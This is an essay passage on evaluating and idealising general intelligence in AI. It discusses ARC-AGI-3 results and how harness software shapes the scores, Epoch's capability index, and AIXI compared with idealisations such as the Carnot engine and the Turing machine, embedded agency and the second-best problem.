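Much of the newest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out what the actions do, guess what counts as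 winning, and plan how to win.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the test, gives the rule, which for each completed level is essentially

level score = (human baseline / system's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and a system takes 40, it scores 25% for the level. An overall score of 25% can therefore mean that a system finished every level but took twice as many actions as people did.

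The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the median of the players who completed the level. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the median player 30, a system that needed 30 would score 44% against the first baseline and 100% against the second.

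ARC Prize also reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least one person solved each game. Participants tried only about nine games in a session, so this doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all. A single AI system has to solve them all to get a perfect score.

When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers the July results, and ARC Prize covers the September results. *ARC Prize 2026*, a short news report by Faisal (2026), covers the December results. ARC Prize tested some models with two "harnesses", which are the software that connects a model to a task.

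| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same day. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games.

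Counting actions leaves out the computation between them, so a system can do any amount of it without losing points. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, which at ARC Prize's basic rates would have paid people for nearly 1,500 attempts.

The count also leaves out preparation, which Chollet's definition of intelligence calls priors. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. ARC Prize credits the model's score to better reasoning. But The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training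 on games of the same genre, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

### The model or the model with its software

In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and uses "compaction", which summarises older material instead of cutting it off. These changes made more difference than how much the model reasoned. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", but 62.7% in the Standard harness with reasoning set to the maximum.

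TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much the harness matters. Once GPT-5.6 Sol could retain its reasoning and use compaction, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

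Scores under both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter depend on the model and the software together, because a model can't play without some software. The Standard harness also imposes an unusual handicap. A person in the same position would lose her train of thought after every move and have only her notes to go on. ARC Prize's human participants had no notepad, but they kept their memories between moves, so in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people played. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way.

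Researchers at Duke University helped test Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness, which is software written by hand for a particular game. The model scored 97.1% on a game they had prepared for but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the competence in the familiar game evidently came from the engineers, just as the maker of Russell and Norvig's clock deserves the credit for its time-zone correction.

Chollet makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. Barack and Jaegle's rule for agents in contexts gives much the same result, since a general memory would be a background condition, like oxygen.

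Zeng and colleagues built a harness that is harder to classify. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. They report a score of about 99% on the public games without changing the models, though ARC Prize has not verified this. The method could be useful for many tasks besides these games. But the score also depends on rerunning any game that scores below 80 with another model and keeping the better result, a second chance that the hiker with the two bottles doesn't have.

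Strong intelligence requires a single agent, but the agent can include software, as long as the same combination of model and software faces every situation. Astra with the Provider Adapter meets this condition across the games. A collection of special harnesses doesn't, unless something in the system can choose the right one.

The two scores are also relevant to the weaker version of strong intelligence, which requires the best program that a machine can run. The Standard run with maximum reasoning cost $26,098, about $7,000 more than the Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9%. Astra in the Standard harness was therefore far from the best program one could run on these games for the same money. Astra with the Provider Adapter may have equally large faults in situations that nobody has tested.

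### Whether the scores fit on one scale

We could infer much more about other situations from a test of unfamiliar games if ability in one area reliably predicted ability in others. The scores in *A Definition of AGI* are consistent with this. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and tied on the other three, so it was the more capable model however we weight the abilities.

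Abilities can improve together without having a single source. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase as they get older, because their feet grow and they learn more words. A newer AI model typically has more computing power and training data than an older one, and its developers have had longer to work on each weakness.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model gives each AI system a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

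1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A system whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. If the slope a is 1, a system two points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one two points below should score 12%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. The systems don't need to take the same tests. If one took only an easy benchmark and another only a hard one, a third system that took both makes it possible to compare them, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other.

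This makes the index useful for following progress over several years, as benchmarks become too easy and researchers replace them. But the calculation gives every system a single capability score even if the data don't fit one scale. Suppose a mathematics benchmark and an image benchmark have the same difficulty and slope. One system scores 80% on mathematics and 40% on images, and another scores 40% on mathematics and 80% on images. The best fit gives both systems the same capability score and predicts 60% on each benchmark, so every prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points.

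A researcher has to examine the prediction errors to find out whether one scale is enough. If one company's models regularly do better than predicted at programming and worse at images, a single capability doesn't fully explain the scores. Small errors would be better evidence for one scale, but they wouldn't show that one capacity causes all the scores, for the reason Thomson gave about the g factor. They also wouldn't be evidence about kinds of task that the benchmarks leave out.

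### Uneven abilities and unequal tests

A system with even ability can still score differently on tests of different difficulty. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. In Epoch's formula, a single level of capability could produce all three scores if the later tests are harder.

Reversals are better evidence. If one system beats another at programming but loses to it at something else, the difficulty of the tests can't explain the result, because both systems took the same tests. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports such a case. Gemini 4 Carbon leads an overall index by the testing company Artificial Analysis with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5, but comes first in only four of the index's nine evaluations. It is behind Claude Opus 5.5 at programming when Claude uses Anthropic's Claude Code software,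 and behind three other companies' models at knowledge work. Some of these differences may be small or due to the software, but they show that a one-point lead on the index can mean little.

The best model for a task can still be poor at it. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score on a test of knowledge and the tendency to make things up, but that score is only 54 on a scale from −100 to 100.

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick compares a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, with people instead of other models. His standard is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, which excludes physical work and dealing with people. From a single request, the model worked out how to control a small keyboard with light-up keys and wrote six games for it. Mollick calls it "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people at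 important parts of many tasks. These are one user's impressions, but they cover long, open-ended tasks that benchmarks tend to miss.

High scores don't always require broad ability either. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard after training from scratch. Leading language models are thousands of times larger. A model this small probably can't hold a conversation or plan a journey, so its score is mainly evidence of skill at these puzzles.

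### From tested to untested situations

If "appropriate" means successful, no current system has strong intelligence, because an AI system would fail at the hiker's choice as easily as a person would. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't change this, though tests can give us reasons to expect success or failure in situations that resemble the tested ones.

Suppose a system solves all 100 games drawn at random from a very large collection. If it failed on more than about 3% of the collection, it would have had less than a 5% chance of solving all 100. This is a useful guarantee, but it applies only to that collection, which could still contain thousands of games the system would never solve. Nobody can draw a random sample from all situations, because there is no list of them and no agreed way to weight them.

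ARC Prize likewise notes that the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Driving a taxi through a wet junction meets none of these conditions, so the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Success on a new kind of test is better evidence of generality than another success on a familiar kind. In February 2026, for example, Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the expert tier. A month later, models of that generation scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ordinary people could solve without instructions. The squared scoring and the loss of reasoning between moves probably exaggerated the gap, but it was still large, and the models' earlier successes gave little reason to expect it.

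By September, Astra had nearly closed it. That is strong evidence that developers can make a system competent at a new kind of task within months, though the developers then do some of the adapting. To see how well a system adapts without their help, we need its results on a kind of test they haven't had time to prepare for. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027. Scores from its first few days will be better evidence of how systems would perform in untested situations than scores from six months later.

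## What an idealised notion of strong intelligence can be used for

Even if no person or machine acts appropriately in every situation, as the strong definition requires, strong intelligence might be useful as an idealisation, which is a description that people know to be false but use to understand real things. Physicists, for example, have learned a great deal from frictionless planes, which don't exist.

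The version of strong intelligence that requires success can't be used this way. A student can calculate how a block would slide down a frictionless plane, but nobody can work out what an always successful agent would do with two unlabelled bottles, because neither choice is right in both situations. A better candidate is an agent with unlimited computing power that always acts reasonably on its evidence. AIXI is the most exact description of such an agent.

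### Kinds of idealisation

Ernan McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985) is a classic account of idealisation, named after Galileo's method of setting complications aside. As Bakshi explains in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (2022), McMullin separated two main forms. In causal idealisation, scientists simplify the physical situation, for example by pumping the air out of a tube before dropping a feather in it. In construct idealisation, they simplify only their model of the situation. AIXI is a construct idealisation, since nobody can give a real agent unlimited computing power.

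According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, McMullin's account allows scientists to simplify a model as long as they can, at least in principle, replace the false assumptions later. Bakshi gives an example from the philosopher John Norton in which this is easy. An object of unit mass falls from rest through a medium with a small friction coefficient μ. If g is the acceleration due to gravity, its speed after t seconds is

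v = (g/μ)(1 − e^(−μt))

In a vacuum, the speed is gt. Suppose g is 9.8 and μ is 0.01. After one second, the simple formula gives 9.8 metres per second and the full formula gives 9.75. After 100 seconds, the simple formula gives 980 and the full one gives 619. The idealisation is very accurate at first and poor later, and we can use the full formula to work out when it is no longer reliable.

Hutter has put some of the missing limits back into AIXI. His version AIXItl considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps per turn. It is computable in principle but not in practice, because it needs roughly t · 2^l steps to choose an action, and even if l is only 300, 2^l is greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It also provides no formula for how far a real agent falls short. AIXI is also unusual for a Galilean idealisation because ignoring the limits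 on computing makes it easy to define but impossible to calculate, whereas ignoring friction makes a calculation easier.

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) adds two kinds to the Galilean one. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the most important causes of something. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists use several models that may conflict, because each is good for a different purpose.

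*Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions* (Mäki, 2019) describes a minimalist example from the nineteenth century. Johann Heinrich von Thünen imagined a single town on a flat plain of equally fertile land. Land near the town is expensive and transport from far away is costly, so rational farmers' land use forms rings around the town. Thünen knew that no such place existed, but he wanted to isolate the effect of distance. AIXI would be a minimalist idealisation of human intelligence if prediction and planning were the main causes of intelligent behavior and everything else in a human mind made little difference. This is a substantial claim about people, and AIXI's equations are not evidence for it.

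Thünen's model can also serve as a benchmark. Real patterns of land use are much less regular than his rings, and a geographer can explain each irregularity by something the model leaves out, such as a river that makes transport cheaper. The sociologist Max Weber used his "ideal types" in the same way. He said they had no instances, and he compared real actions with them to find out where and why the actions differed from the types.

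Strong intelligence seems most promising as a benchmark, because a benchmark doesn't need to match anything real. But a benchmark is useful only if someone can work out what it implies.

### The Carnot engine as a benchmark

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot described an ideal engine that sets a limit for every real one. A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work, and releases the rest to something cold. The largest share that any engine can turn into work is

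1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

where both temperatures are in kelvin. Between 600 K and 300 K, the limit is 50%. An engine that converts 35% of its heat is therefore 15 percentage points short, and its designers can look for the loss in friction or escaping heat.

The limit holds for any design, and proving this requires no knowledge of how the engine works. Suppose an engine reached 60% efficiency between these temperatures. From 100 joules of heat, it would produce 60 joules of work and release 40 joules to the cold side. A Carnot engine running in reverse could use that work to take 60 joules from the cold side and deliver 120 to the hot side. Together, the two machines would move 20 joules of heat from cold to hot without outside work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

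AIXI's score is also a limit for every design, since no agent can have a higher universal intelligence. But nobody can calculate this score, whereas Carnot's limit on an engine's efficiency can be calculated from two temperatures. The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness estimated the scores of several learning agents by running them on randomly generated programs. We can use this method to compare real agents, but not to measure how far below AIXI they are.

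A benchmark like Carnot's is available for a small environment with known rules. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) uses a standard problem in which one door hides a tiger and another a pot of gold. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and earns 10 if it finds the gold. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and correctly indicates where the tiger is 85% of the time.

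A sensible agent listens until the sounds have pointed to one door more often than the other by some margin, then opens the door they pointed to less often. If the problem restarts each time, the results are as follows.

| Margin before opening | Chance of finding the gold | Average turns per round | Average points per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 2 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 97% | 3.7 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 5.2 | 0.98 |

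The best margin is 2, so an agent that averages 0.5 points per turn is about 0.6 short of the maximum. Carnot's limit allows the same kind of measurement for heat engines. But the agent's benchmark depends on knowing all the rules of one environment, so it measures competence in that situation, not strong intelligence.

### A practical version of AIXI

Veness and colleagues compare AIXI with minimax, the principle of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. No computer can apply minimax to every possible continuation of a chess game, but the principle guided the design of programs that look several moves ahead. Veness and colleagues wanted AIXI to guide the design of learning agents in a similar way, and they present their own agent as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI.

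AIXI weighs every program that could describe its environment. The practical agent instead uses prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. One tree might predict a 1 with probability 0.9 if the last bit was 0, and with probability 0.2 if it was 1. Simpler trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI. There are 5 possible tree structures that use at most the last two bits, and 458,330 that use at most the last five. Context tree weighting updates the whole mixture of trees without processing each one separately.

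AIXI also considers every possible future before it acts. The practical agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some of them and spends more time on actions that look promising.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent in nine small environments and describe the results as encouraging. The agent had to learn how each environment worked while trying to earn rewards. One environment was a corridor of four identical-looking cells with a reward in the third. Another was a version of Pac-Man with 65,536 possible observations.

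The agent's range is much narrower than AIXI's. The theoretical case for it covers environments with fixed rules, where each turn depends on only a limited number of recent ones and no mistake is permanent. Suppose a clerk gives a visitor a locker number and asks for it 10,000 turns later. An agent that looks back only 100 turns will have lost the number, whereas AIXI's hypotheses include programs that connect the two events. The requirement that no mistake be permanent also excludes the hiker's choice between two bottles. Even within these limits, Veness and colleagues say that their argument for the agent's long-run success isn't completely rigorous.

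Much of the later work on AIXI has changed one assumption at a time. For example, BayesExp adds deliberate exploration, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* replaces rewards with more general goals. Today's leading language models, however, did not come from attempts to approximate AIXI.

### Whether real minds approximate an ideal

Kaarel Hänni, in *general intelligence is not that definite*, thinks it is a mistake to describe a person or a language model as a computable approximation to AIXI. He compares it to calling a particular theorem an approximation to a grand formula for all of mathematics. The realists whom Oldenburg and colleagues describe similarly rank systems by how closely they approximate one universal process.

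A mathematician proves a theorem by using many particular ideas, such as vectors or proof by contradiction, rather than by a shortened search through all possible proofs. Somebody had to discover each of those ideas. Hänni makes the same point about weather forecasting. An "approximate universal prediction algorithm" might forecast the weather as humanity did, by evolving, developing language, doing physics, inventing computers and writing good simulations. Calling this whole history an approximation to universal prediction leaves out almost everything that explains why the forecasts are accurate.

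The ideas also keep accumulating. People coin words and invent mathematical concepts, then think with them. Hänni's short summary of thinking is that "one finds good components for thinking, and puts them to use". He argues that any system has to do this to get far in mathematics with a feasible amount of computing. Someone who understood only the system's original design would then not understand how it worked later, just as someone could know the laws of a universe without understanding the life that arose in it.

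Leike and Hutter's lookup table can nearly match AIXI's score without any learning or planning of its own, which supports part of this argument. So even if we knew an agent's score was close to AIXI's, we could not infer how the agent worked.

Hänni accepts that comparing a real thing with an infinite ideal is sometimes appropriate, though he doesn't say when. He also thinks there is "a unity to being good at things", which he admits is in tension with his view of a mind as a collection of very different discoveries. The correlations between people's scores on mental tests may be an example of this unity, although Thomson's model shows that many separate processes could produce them.

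### What Turing machines reveal about computers

Norton distinguishes approximations from idealisations. An approximation is an inexact description of a real thing. An idealisation is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the real thing inexactly. "The stone's speed is about gt" is an approximation, while a stone falling in a vacuum is an idealisation. Hänni may be right that "this person is roughly AIXI" is a bad description, but AIXI could still be a useful idealisation.

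Turing machines are probably the best precedent for an idealised notion of intelligence. They have unlimited memory, which no physical computer has, and they contain none of the inventions that make a laptop work well. But a Turing machine can compute anything a laptop can, so Turing's proof that no general method can identify the programs that run forever also applies to laptops. If a company advertises software that detects every such program, we can reject the claim without examining the software.

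The abilities of a Turing machine do not carry over so easily to real computers. It can multiply numbers of any length, but a laptop eventually runs out of memory.

Limits can also carry over from ideal to practical systems in file compression, one of Hänni's own examples. No compression program can shorten more than a small fraction of all strings by much, whatever ideas it uses. This holds even though, as Hänni points out, a practical program uses a finite number of ideas, a negligible fraction of what ideal compression would draw on.

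We must be more careful when generalising from AIXI than from a Turing machine, because AIXI can't do everything that other agents can. It has the highest average score, but a specialist may succeed in an environment where AIXI fails, so AIXI's failure doesn't show that every agent would fail there. A proof about all agents does justify that conclusion. Since no agent can be sure of choosing correctly in both of the hiker's situations, no future AI system can be sure of it, however much computing power it has.

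### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), the AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe another difference between AIXI and real agents. AIXI deals with its environment much as a person plays a video game. The player is outside the game, affects it only by pressing buttons, and can be far more complicated than anything in it. Real agents are "embedded", meaning that they are part of the world they have to understand and act on, and are much smaller than it.

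AIXI can't consider the hypothesis that it is part of its environment. All its hypotheses are computable, and AIXI isn't, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. No robot could actually run AIXI, but if one did, it could consider the hypothesis that pouring water on a certain metal box will end all its rewards, but not the hypothesis that the box contains the computer choosing its actions.

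Nothing in AIXI's environment can change how AIXI chooses, so AIXI is a poor guide to situations in which an agent's own workings matter. One example is the robot goalkeeper that has a copy of its opponent's program. Another is a man deciding how much to drink an hour before an exam, because the alcohol will affect how well he thinks.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* tries to correct this. It describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their perceptions, and so treat themselves as part of the universe. Agents with similar programs can then reason about each other and cooperate in ways that agents separate from their environment can't. The universal version of these agents still relies on the false assumption that an agent can use an incomputable prior.

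### When moving closer to the ideal makes an agent worse

Even if AIXI is the best possible agent, making a real agent more like it won't necessarily make that agent better. This is an example of what is known in economics as the problem of the second best. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an ideal market, meeting more of the others may make it worse. For example, breaking up a monopoly usually brings a market closer to free competition. But if the factories pollute a river and nobody can stop the pollution, the extra production may do more harm than good.

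Veness and colleagues met a similar problem. AIXI explores only when the information is worth the reward lost by exploring. This rule suits an agent that can plan for its whole life, but their agent can plan only a limited number of turns ahead.

Suppose a familiar lever pays 0.5 every turn. An unfamiliar one has a 30% chance of paying 1 every turn, and otherwise never pays anything. An agent that plans m turns ahead expects 0.5m from the familiar lever. If it tries the unfamiliar lever once and then keeps to the better one, it expects

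0.3m + 0.7 · 0.5(m − 1) = 0.65m − 0.35

An agent that plans 100 turns ahead expects about 65 from trying the new lever and 50 from ignoring it, so it tries the lever. An agent that plans two turns ahead expects 0.95 from trying it and 1 from ignoring it, so it never tries the lever and earns 50 over 100 turns. If its designers made it try the new lever on the first turn, it would earn about 65 on average.

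Veness and colleagues force their agent to explore occasionally, although AIXI would never need this. In the mail-sorting machine, the program that reads each address more accurately sorts fewer letters correctly. A Carnot engine reaches maximum efficiency only by running infinitely slowly, so it could not move a car.

AIXI's behaviour is therefore not a reliable guide for a limited agent. We can put the limits back one at a time to find out which conclusions about AIXI also hold for real agents. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, describe physicists checking idealised models this way. Critics object that nobody has a complete description of the world to compare a model with. Luo and Chua reply that a comparison with a somewhat more realistic model is often enough. For example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld added it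 a few years later, and his version agreed with Bohr's for electrons moving much more slowly than light. This gave physicists a reason to rely on Bohr's model at those speeds, although Sommerfeld's model was also idealised.

AIXI's ability to explore whenever it is worthwhile fails this test, because it disappears when an agent can plan only two turns ahead. The problem of dogmatic priors passes, because an agent with such a prior avoids the lever it expects to lead to hell whether it plans one turn ahead or a million. This is a good reason to look for such assumptions in real learning systems, but only testing a particular system can show whether it has them.
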